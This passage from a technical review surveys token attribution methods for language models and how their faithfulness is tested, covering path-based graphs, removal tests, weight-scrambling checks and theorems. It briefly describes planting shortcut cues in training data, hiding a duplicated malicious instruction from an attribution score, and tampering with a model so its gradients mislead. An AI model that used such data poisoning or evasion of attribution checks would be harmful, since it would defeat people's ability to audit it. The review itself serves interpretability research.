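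CAGE drops negative scores, so it doesn't show when one token makes a later one less likely. It can also miss indirect support. Suppose a word in the prompt makes the model less likely to write a doubt, but the model writes it anyway, and the doubt makes its eventual answer less likely. The word indirectly supported the answer, but CAGE misses this because it discards both negative scores. Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because keeping them made the path sums flip sign and grow very large in their examples.

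In their ablation on MorehopQA, these constraints helped some base methods but not others. For Qwen 3 8B with sentence masking, the removal score (lower is better) was 0.186 with both constraints, 0.212 without the rescaling and 0.214 with neither. With attention × integrated gradients, the scores were 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354, so the constraints made little difference and leaving out the rescaling was slightly better.

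Walker and Ewetz also say that the graph is not meant to describe the model's internal computation. It also doesn't show what the model would have written if the prompt had been different. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish between explaining the model's internal mechanisms, explaining how a change would affect newly sampled reasoning, and explaining one fixed text. Their method, AttriCoT, explains a fixed text. It removes one step of the prompt or reasoning at a time, measures the log-probabilities of all the later steps, and fits a linear model to get a signed score for each pair of steps. It needs log-probabilities but not the model's weights. However, removing single steps has the same problem with redundancy as leave-one-out.

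In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a token influence graph can predict what happens when the model regenerates its reasoning. They built the graph from average attention weights and kept only the influence that reaches the answer. They then hid 20% of the tokens from attention while Qwen3-4B-Base regenerated its solutions to arithmetic problems. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they hid the tokens with the most influence flowing through them, 29.5% when they hid random tokens and 14.9% when they hid those with the least. The graph therefore contains causal information, even though attention weights are a crude starting point. But many of the tokens with the most influence flowing through them were punctuation marks, line breaks and mathematical symbols, which would do little to help a reader understand why the model gave its answer.

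### The cost of long outputs

Building the graph token by token requires a separate set of scores for every generated token. With 20-step integrated gradients, a 5,000-token response requires 100,000 gradient computations. Pan and colleagues report that a response of this length takes over 10 hours. Scoring sentences by perturbation takes less compute, because a single forward pass with one sentence removed is enough to measure the effect on every later sentence.

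FlashTrace, the method of Pan and colleagues, explains a whole span of generated tokens together. It uses ALTI's measure of how close a contribution vector is to the output. In an attention head, source token *j* contributes its value vector $v_j$ to each position *i* with weight $\alpha_{ij}$, so its total contribution to a span *S* is

$$\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}v_j = v_j\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_{ij}$$

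The program can add up the weights first and process each value vector only once, however long the span is. With a 100-token prompt and about 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest of the other methods took over 38 minutes.

The program has to add up an attention weight for every pair of target and source tokens, although Pan and colleagues describe the computation as linear in the length of the text. Storing the weights can also take too much memory. For 10,000 tokens, one head's attention map has 100 million entries, or 200 megabytes at two bytes each, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such maps. Programs can avoid storing full maps by recomputing the weights in small blocks.

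To trace the answer back to the prompt, FlashTrace first explains the answer and then explains the reasoning tokens, weighted by the scores they just received. One such hop gives the correct 0.82 and 0.18 in the small example. But if every reasoning step takes 80% of its score from earlier reasoning, one hop leaves 64% of the answer's attribution untraced. Pan and colleagues also traced every reasoning token separately on MorehopQA, which improved the removal score from 0.128 to 0.116 but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

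The hops made almost no difference. The removal score was 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three, although Pan and colleagues write that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness. FlashTrace still scored better on this dataset than the other methods they tested, but that advantage can't come from following the reasoning back to the prompt.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid path sums and keep negative scores. They run the model on the original prompt and again with the prompt tokens of interest masked, using the same response *y* both times. The explained output is the change in the log-probability of the whole response:

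$$\Delta F = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y\mid x_{\text{masked}})$$

A single backward pass then divides this change among the masked tokens. Like DeepLIFT, DeltaTrace replaces derivatives with ratios of actual changes, so an input can get credit even where the output has levelled off. When attention weights and values both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them, so a token can also get credit for its effect on the attention weights.

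The response is identical in both runs, so all the credit goes to the prompt. In the apple problem, "4" should get a high score because the model would have been unlikely to write "3 + 4 = 7" without it. However, the scores explain the whole response, not just the answer, so a prompt token that affected only an irrelevant remark also gets credit.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best removal score in 10 of 13 tasks. The score on mathematics problems fell from 0.349 with FlashTrace to 0.232, but FlashTrace did better on all three tasks that asked for several separate items from a text. These tests slightly favour DeltaTrace, because they mask tokens the same way it does and also measure the probability of the whole response. On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total with peak memory of 18.8 gigabytes, while FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds with a peak of 21.5 gigabytes. DeltaTrace's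 extra memory grows linearly with text length, but its computation still grows quadratically in models with ordinary attention.

### Images and conversations with tools

Vision-language models treat patches of an image as tokens, so a token influence graph can include them. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model's reasoning relies on an officer's cap. The cap ranks 164th of 176 image patches by direct score and 51st if we follow only the strongest path through the reasoning. It ranks 2nd if we add up all the paths, because many weak paths carry its influence.

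VTRACE uses a path sum like CAGE's, but with an adjustable weight for path length and without making each row sum to 1. It also corrects for a tendency of text tokens to outrank image patches by masking the image alone, the text alone, and both together, then using Shapley values to split the joint effect between image and text. If the log-probability of the response falls by 2 without the image, 6 without the text and 10 without either, the image's share is (2 + 10 − 6)/2 = 3, or 30% of the total.

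VTRACE did better than seven other methods, including FlashTrace, on six visual reasoning benchmarks. Following indirect paths mattered a great deal, unlike in FlashTrace's own ablation. The average removal score rose from 0.187 to 0.273 without them, but only to 0.200 without the correction between image and text. VTRACE builds its graph once and reuses it, so explaining all the generated tokens took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 for a single span. At about 3,000 tokens, it used 31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 87 for AttnLRP.

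In a conversation with an AI agent, the source of a claim can be many turns back. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline agent that tells a customer "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Direct attribution gives the highest score to the previous turn, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist applies an attribution method to the claim, then to the turns that scored highest, and so on until it reaches text the model didn't write. In the example, this leads back to the customer's illness and to an insurance record the agent had looked up much earlier.

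Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found, from 11–38% to 82–94%. Other language models labeled most of the correct sources, with some human checks, so the test measures agreement with a plausible account of the conversation. Tokengeist can also use an open model to explain a transcript from a closed one, as Tang and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 conversations. The scores then describe how the open model connects the turns, which may differ from what GPT-4.1 relied on.

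## Testing scores by removing tokens

Most of the comparisons so far rely on removal tests. If the tokens with the highest attribution scores support a prediction, removing them should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only them should change it little. The results depend on choices that are easy to overlook.

### The procedure on a short prompt

Let *f* be the explained output, such as the probability of "Germany", and let $R_k$ be the *k* highest-scored tokens of the prompt *x*. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are

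$$\mathrm{comp}_k = f(x) - f(x\setminus R_k), \qquad \mathrm{suff}_k = f(x) - f(R_k)$$

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a *low* number means that the top tokens are nearly sufficient. Researchers usually average both scores over several values of *k*.

Deletion and insertion curves use the whole ranking. For a deletion curve, we remove tokens one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and plot the output after each step. For an insertion curve, we start with an empty or fully masked prompt and restore the tokens in the same order. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, so the area under the curve should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

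Take the prompt "Berlin is the capital of", and suppose a method ranks its tokens "Berlin", "capital", "of", "is", "the". As a control, we use the random ranking "is", "capital", "the", "Berlin", "of". The probabilities of "Germany" in this table are invented:

| Tokens removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, method | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
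| Deletion, random | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Insertion, method | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Insertion, random | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With *k* = 2, the method has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, compared with 0.50 and 0.87 for the random ranking. The average height of the deletion curve is 0.17 for the method and 0.43 for the random ranking. For the insertion curve, it is 0.55 for the method and 0.27 for the random ranking.

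An insertion test adds information beyond a deletion test only if it starts with more than the top-scoring tokens missing. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, computes insertion by masking the selected tokens, restoring them and measuring the rise in probability. If the rest of the text is intact, that rise equals the drop a deletion test would measure.

The test also has to measure the quantity the scores explain, as *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out. If the scores explain the logit of "barking" minus the logit of "crying", measuring the drop in the probability of "barking" tests a different claim. The paper used a matching test for next-token predictions, and its attribution ranking beat random orders for 91% of targets under deletion and 78% under insertion.

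### Comparing with chance

In the Berlin example, the random ranking's comprehensiveness of 0.50 would seem high on its own. A single random ranking isn't enough as a control either, because four of the ten possible pairs of tokens include "Berlin", and removing any of them would probably destroy the prediction.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. They keep the top 20% of tokens and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

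$$\text{retention} = \frac{f(R)-f(\varnothing)}{f(x)-f(\varnothing)}$$

Here *R* is the set of kept tokens and $f(\varnothing)$ is the output for an empty input. With two tokens kept in the Berlin example, retention is 0.61 for the method and 0.02 for the control. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats.

One study tested attention weights and gradient scores for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. Deleting the other tokens gave a win rate below 50%, worse than chance, in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and score type. Most of these 18 used gradient scores, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence above the words relevant to the task.

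Basu and Chakraborty also scored steps of written reasoning for ten larger models. They counted a raw comprehensiveness above 0.5 as a pass and set a pass mark of 55% for the win rate. The two results differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of them only the raw score passed. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 on one question-answering task but a win rate of 19%. Removing almost any steps damaged the output, so the high raw score was little evidence of a good explanation.

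### Altered text and the choice of replacement

Like leave-one-out, removal tests don't separate the effect of the missing words from the effect of the odd text that remains. *Noiser* (2025) argues that even small substitutions can take a text outside what the model was trained on. Its attribution method instead adds small, bounded noise to the embeddings without changing the prediction. This keeps the input close to the original, but it doesn't show what would happen if a token were absent.

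Sufficiency tests alter the text even more. When Hong and colleagues gave LLaMA 2 7B only the top-scored half of a factual prompt, the probability of the correct answer changed by 82% with DePass's usual rule and by 92% with its linear alternative. The usual rule did better, but much of the change in both cases probably came from giving the model only half a sentence.

Replacing tokens instead of deleting them preserves the length of the text, but it can change which method wins. Basu and Chakraborty also tried filling the gaps with tokens from other examples in the dataset, after excluding tokens that strongly suggest a label. These are the win rates for a Llama 3.2 model on e-SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another:

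| Scores | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention scored slightly higher than gradients with deletion, but gradients scored 41 points higher with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's attention scores rose instead, from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little coherent text. Switching between deletion and replacement moved 5 of 28 attention results across the 55% mark. The two tests nearly agreed for a Qwen 2.5 model on e-SNLI, where attention scored 77.3% and 77.5%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both tests, since a result is more trustworthy when they agree.

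No replacement for a removed token is neutral, because each implies a different definition of absence. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacements drawn without regard to the remaining tokens and replacements drawn to fit them. The two definitions are equivalent only when the tokens are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. Another option is to fine-tune the model on altered text before the test, but Basu and Chakraborty note that the test then no longer applies to the model people use.

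Raw removal scores are also hard to compare across models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest average drops any ranking could achieve depend on the model. An average of 0.7 for one model and 0.5 for another therefore doesn't mean the first model's explanations are more faithful. *Normalized AOPC* rescales each score relative to the model's highest and lowest possible scores, although finding these takes a lot of computation.

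### When either of two tokens is enough

If either of two mentions of Berlin is enough for the model to predict "Germany", every ranking has a comprehensiveness of zero at *k* = 1. At *k* = 2, comprehensiveness is high only if both mentions are ranked in the top two. A method that ranks one mention first and the other tenth has a flat deletion curve until the tenth step.

Sufficiency has the opposite bias. Keeping either mention preserves the prediction, so a method that finds only one can get a perfect result. A method can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other, because sufficiency requires only enough evidence to preserve the prediction, while comprehensiveness requires all of it.

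Redundancy is also common inside models. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found attention self-repair in every input they examined, occurring on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. They report this in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, another version of the GIM paper.

GIM tries to credit both tokens when two are redundant. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue instead that repetition deserves no credit. They score each passage of a prompt by the information it adds about the next token beyond what the other passages provide. In their example, someone asks three people for directions, and the second repeats the first while the third contradicts them. Sengupta and colleagues would give the first person the credit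 and the second almost none.

But their score can't produce that result. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero, because each adds nothing once the other is known. This also contradicts their proposition that adding a redundant passage leaves the existing scores unchanged, since adding a copy reduces the original's score to zero. They want to stop repeated malicious instructions from getting too much credit, but an attacker could hide an instruction from this score by including it twice.

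### Soft perturbation

The tests above use only the ranking of the tokens, not how far apart their scores are. In 2024, Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed soft perturbation, which uses the scores themselves, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The method keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. To test comprehensiveness, it removes each embedding with that probability instead.

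The program then measures the Hellinger distance between the original next-token distribution and the new one. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $H_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, the two measures are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\,H_0-H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

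Higher is better for both, unlike with ordinary sufficiency.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this procedure. The average score determines how many words the program is expected to keep, so a method with higher scores can do better simply because more of the text survives. They demonstrated this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

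| Scores | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan) | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random scores had higher soft sufficiency than every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own, which kept the second-largest number of words.

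To correct this, they choose a retention rate $\pi$ and raise each method's scores to a power $\alpha$ that makes their average equal to it:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where *m* is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps 1.6 words on average and the second keeps 1.1. For a retention rate of 0.533, the first method's scores need no change. The second method's scores need a power of ½, which turns them into 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so the difference disappears. Huang and Chan repeat the test at rates from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. For comprehensiveness, $\pi$ is the expected fraction removed.

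### Grad-ELLM on Llama and Mistral

Grad-ELLM combines gradients with the value vectors that attention moves between positions. In each selected layer, the score of token *i* is

$$s_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_i\, g\cdot v_i\bigr)$$

where $v_i$ is the value vector at the token's position and *g* is the gradient of the predicted logit with respect to the attention output at the last position. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the match between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 instead of passed through softmax. This gives more tokens a substantial score. Like raw attention, Grad-ELLM ignores the mixing of information in earlier layers. It takes 0.32 seconds per film review, compared with 6.45 for integrated gradients and 45.2 for Value Zeroing.

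Huang and Chan tested it with the corrected measures on two sentiment datasets, a yes-or-no question dataset and two text-generation datasets. The table shows the averages, where higher is better throughout:

| Method | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, comprehensiveness | Llama, sufficiency | Mistral, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.487 | 0.454 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.505 | 0.460 |
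| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.467 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
| Attention (last layer) | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.463 |
| Random | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.427 | 0.365 |

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama as well. No method dominated on sufficiency.

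Grad-ELLM's lead is less secure than it looks. On the smaller Llama, it comes from the yes-or-no questions, where the measure reached 2.4. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly below attention and Value Zeroing, which both average 0.57. On Mistral, it leads DeepLIFT by only 0.003. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for each dataset and model using these same measures, which favours their method.

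Most of the methods did better than random only when the retention rate was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words wrongly.

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, counting how often the predicted class changed. At deletion, Value Zeroing was best on Llama and attention was best on Mistral. At insertion, DeepLIFT was best on Llama and saliency was best on Mistral. Grad-ELLM did worse at insertion than every method except ReAGent and random scores. They attribute this to Grad-ELLM's evenly spread scores, since a little noise can easily change their order.

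### Recomputed or frozen attention

Removing a token's embedding also changes the attention weights in later computation. In their main tests, Huang and Chan let the model recompute these weights, so the result reflects both the missing content and the change in attention. In a second version, they reuse the attention weights from the original prompt, so only the content changes.

Recomputing attention after removing a token is better for predicting what an edited prompt would do. Freezing attention at its original values isolates the information that each token supplied in the original run, and prevents attention from shifting to compensate for the removed token (self-repair).

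When attention was frozen on Llama, Value Zeroing rose from eighth of nine methods to first on comprehensiveness, and Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM stayed first. Value Zeroing also keeps the attention weights fixed in the layer it alters, so the test with frozen attention probably suits it.

### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes two conditions for faithfulness, which apply to a stated set of interventions such as masking one token:

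- *Agreement*: the scores must predict how much each intervention changes the output, within a chosen tolerance.
- *Validity*: the interventions must produce inputs of a kind that the model saw in training.

If "Berlin" has a score of 4 for the "Germany" logit but masking it lowers the logit by 9, the scores fail the agreement condition at a tolerance of 1. The paper argues that gradient methods generally fail this condition, because the effect of a tiny change doesn't predict the effect of removing a word unless the model is nearly linear between the original input and the one without the word. It also argues that perturbation methods fail the validity condition, because zeros, random tokens and arbitrary masks are unlike the training data. Vector-based scores must meet the agreement condition too, but with frozen attention they leave out part of the effect of removing a token.

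The paper's model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in masked tokens during training, so masking is a valid intervention for it. But its input scores, computed by integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline, can still disagree with the effects of masking individual tokens. Completeness ensures only that the scores add up to the effect of masking the *whole* prompt. When two tokens are redundant, a score of one half for each doesn't predict the effect of masking either one alone. The integration path also passes through blends of the mask's embedding and a word's embedding. The paper describes these blends as states the model was trained on, but masking in training produces only the two endpoints.

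### Which methods lead

Two of the main comparisons from 2025 leave out the strongest methods from the other family. Hong and colleagues didn't compare DePass, a vector-based method, with the gradient-based methods AttnLRP or GIM, and Edin and colleagues didn't test any vector-based methods.

Outscoring integrated gradients can also be weak evidence that a method is good, because integrated gradients sometimes scores very low. In Edin and colleagues' results for film reviews, integrated gradients and GIM both had a comprehensiveness of 0.60 for Gemma-2 2B. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, integrated gradients scored 0.00 and GIM scored 0.83.

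The more direct evidence favours methods with a modified backward pass. Jantsch and colleagues' backward method beat DePass, and on most tasks DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace, which uses ALTI's vector-based measure. Tan and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than plain gradients for diagnosing model failures. CP-LRP, a version of relevance propagation, did about as well as AttnLRP, so AttnLRP's extra rules may matter little for diagnosing failures.

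For recent text generators, modified gradients currently have the best record on comprehensiveness and deletion. Vector-based methods often beat plain gradients on these two metrics, and they did best in earlier tests on BERT classifiers. On sufficiency and insertion, neither family is consistently better, and simple methods such as gradient × input remain competitive.

New methods tend to do best in the comparisons in the papers that introduce them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which adds second derivatives to the scores, reports that its method came first on all five measures in one comparison and again in tests that retrain the model. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that its own came first or second in every setting when whitespace replaced the top tokens. However, a very incomplete explanation can score well on a removal test. *DMDIntel* notes that integrated gradients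 caused large drops in accuracy on hate speech by picking out a few explicit slurs, even though it missed words that mattered in context.

The ranking of the methods changes with the model and with what replaces the removed tokens, so anyone who relies on the scores should repeat the test on their own model. For one method and one kind of replacement, Basu and Chakraborty's version of the test needs 53 forward passes per prompt: one each for the original prompt, the empty input and the top-scored tokens, and 50 for the random sets.

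## Tests with a known answer, and what theory rules out

Removal tests have no known correct answer to compare against, but some researchers design experiments in which they know part of the answer beforehand. They either scramble a model's weights, which ought to change the attribution scores, or train a model to rely on a chosen token and check whether a method finds it.

### Scrambling the weights

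Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two checks using image classifiers. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the scores before and after. The second compares the trained network's scores with those of a new network trained to memorise shuffled labels, which got more than 95% of its training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method gives similar scores for the trained network and for either of the others, we can't learn much from its scores about what the trained network learned.

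Plain gradients changed in both checks. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, barely changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any trained model.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. When the comparison kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation between old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When it used absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. They stayed similar because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient is. Only the digit's pixels can have nonzero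 scores, so the heatmap has the shape of the digit even when the network's weights are random.

The weight check gives a different result for text than for images. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated it on a BERT sentiment classifier. After the weights were randomised, the median cosine similarity between the old and new integrated-gradients scores was close to zero, with or without multiplying by the input. They point out that embeddings have no visible pattern for the multiplication to copy, and that positive and negative terms tend to cancel when summed over a token's embedding dimensions.

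The check is still worth running on any method that modifies the backward pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a form of relevance propagation for image classifiers. Its scores hardly changed when the last three feed-forward layers were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. But high similarity doesn't necessarily mean the method is at fault. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that similarity can remain high because some structure from the input survives when the upper layers are random. Passing the check also proves little, since scores drawn at random would pass too, because they change from one run to the next.

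Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used randomly labelled text to look for biases in attribution methods. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, on sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas. With random labels, there was nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance. Across many sequences, an unbiased method should therefore rank each position highest about equally often.

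For each method, Kamp and colleagues recorded the position of the highest-scored token, pooled the results from ten training runs, and measured how far the positions were from an even spread (0 is perfectly even and 1 is the maximum distance). On the strings of full stops and commas, the distance for plain gradients was 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where the top token was very often the first one. For integrated gradients, it was 0.11 and 0.16. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, so a removal test would not have shown the difference.

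It is less clear that the gradients were wrong. A classifier trained on noise still computes some function of its input, and that function may be most sensitive to the first position. Kamp and colleagues blame the methods, partly because different methods showed different preferences on the same classifiers. But a method that measures sensitivity and one that measures contribution could differ this way and both be correct.

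### Planting a shortcut

A planted shortcut gives a firmer answer, because the researcher knows which tokens the model needs. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, took three datasets of labelled text and added 20% more examples containing invented tokens that determined the label. They used three kinds of rule:

- *Single token*: one invented token means a positive label and another means a negative one.
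- *Token in context*: these tokens determine the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

They then checked that the models trained on the mixed data had learned the rule. On test texts labeled by the rule, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time. So the planted tokens had to be the ones that mattered. A method's precision is the fraction of planted tokens that it ranks at the top, counting only the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others.

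The table shows precision on short film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, a recurrent network. The baseline for integrated gradients was a mask token for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
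| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The ranking of the methods reverses between the two models. The gradient norm is nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically finds only one of the two tokens in a pair. Gradient × input does well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. Success on an easy rule also doesn't carry over to a harder one. On long film reviews, the precision of gradient × input for the LSTM fell from 1.00 when the rule depended on a single token to 0.35 when it depended on a token in context.

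Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient vectors, instead of taking their norm, cut precision on the single-token rule from 0.99 to about 0.4. For integrated gradients on BERT, explaining the probability instead of the logit cut precision from 0.71 to 0.48, while increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients had exactly the same precision as gradient × input in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. This is probably because BERT normalises its embeddings before the first layer, so shrinking them all by the same factor changes almost nothing.

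Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT. That advice may not carry over to text generators, since plain gradients did about as well as random scores in Jantsch and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Invented tokens that fully determine a label are also an unusually clear target, because they matter by any definition.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more natural cue in GPT-2, the name of an actor. They fine-tuned the model to classify film reviews, and in about 0.3% of the training reviews they inserted one actor's name if the review was positive or another's if it was negative. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they swapped in the name linked to negative reviews, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they swapped in the name linked to positive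 ones.

They then tested whether each method's scores distinguished the planted name from a random name in the same review. LIME and their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, separated the two better than integrated gradients. Their method finds attention heads whose output strongly favours one label, then scores each position by the head's attention weight multiplied by how far the vector there pushes towards that label. This takes one forward pass, compared with 3,000 for LIME. However, it credits positions rather than tokens, so if the model has gathered a sentence's meaning at the full stop, the full stop gets the credit. The method also suits this shortcut, since Eshuijs and colleagues developed it after finding that such heads carried the actor's influence.

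GPT-2 is from 2019, and these results don't show which method would find a shortcut in a much larger model. Because the methods' rankings differ so much between BERT and an LSTM, the safest course is to plant the suspected kind of shortcut in a copy of the model being studied and see which method finds it.

### What disagreement proves

Without a planted answer, users often have only the results of several methods, which contradict one another. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which the token "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient × input and LIME, and one in between from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected the classifier of reacting to famous names could not tell from these scores whether it does.

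Methods can conflict in this way without any of them being wrong. The gradient norm measures sensitivity while integrated gradients measures contribution, and two contribution methods can differ because they use different baselines. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

In the single-token test on short reviews, gradient × input failed to rank the decisive token first in 71% of cases for BERT, which is hard to defend under any reasonable definition of importance. If two methods are meant to measure the same thing for the same output and baseline but give different results, at least one must be inaccurate. Agreement is only limited evidence of accuracy, because methods that rely on the same gradients can share the same errors.

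Kamp and colleagues tested whether an attribution method that disagrees with the others is more likely to be wrong. In their random-label experiments, the method whose position preferences differed most from the others' was also the furthest from an even spread in all six combinations of model and dataset. For token preferences, this held in four of the six. They found a similar but weaker pattern with classifiers trained to recognise statements about cause and effect. These results are a reason to suspect an outlier, but they come from only two BERT-type models, and most of the methods could still be wrong together.

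A better way to settle a disagreement between methods is to test what each one implies. Tan and colleagues compared plain gradients with two forms of relevance propagation, AttnLRP and CP-LRP, on 60 failures of recent language models. When a model broke an instruction not to use commas, plain gradients gave their highest scores to words about content and style, such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while the two relevance methods gave high scores to "not allowed" and "commas". They then masked the top-scored tokens until the model stopped preferring the wrong token. This worked in all 60 cases with either relevance method but sometimes failed with plain gradients. CP-LRP needed only two masked tokens on average.

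All these comparisons assume that nobody has tampered with the model. Junlin Wang and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can alter a language model so that its gradients are misleading while its predictions stay essentially the same.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Attribution methods can fail even without tampering or a poor implementation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large class of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a feature's attribution score alone may be no better than a guess at how the output would respond if that feature changed somewhat.

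A model with a single input number shows why. Let the real input be 2 and the baseline 0. Completeness then forces the score to equal $f(2)-f(0)$, whatever the function does in between. Each of these five invented models consists of straight lines between the values shown:

| Model | *f*(0) | *f*(1) | *f*(2) | *f*(3) | Score | If the input rises slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | Output rises |
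| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Output stays the same |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output stays the same |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Output rises |

Models A, B and C have the same score but respond in three different ways. C and D behave identically near the real input but have different scores. Model E has a score of zero even though its output depends on the input. The plain gradient at 2 is correct for all five because it depends only on each model's behavior near that point.

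The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity: if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. It also makes two assumptions:

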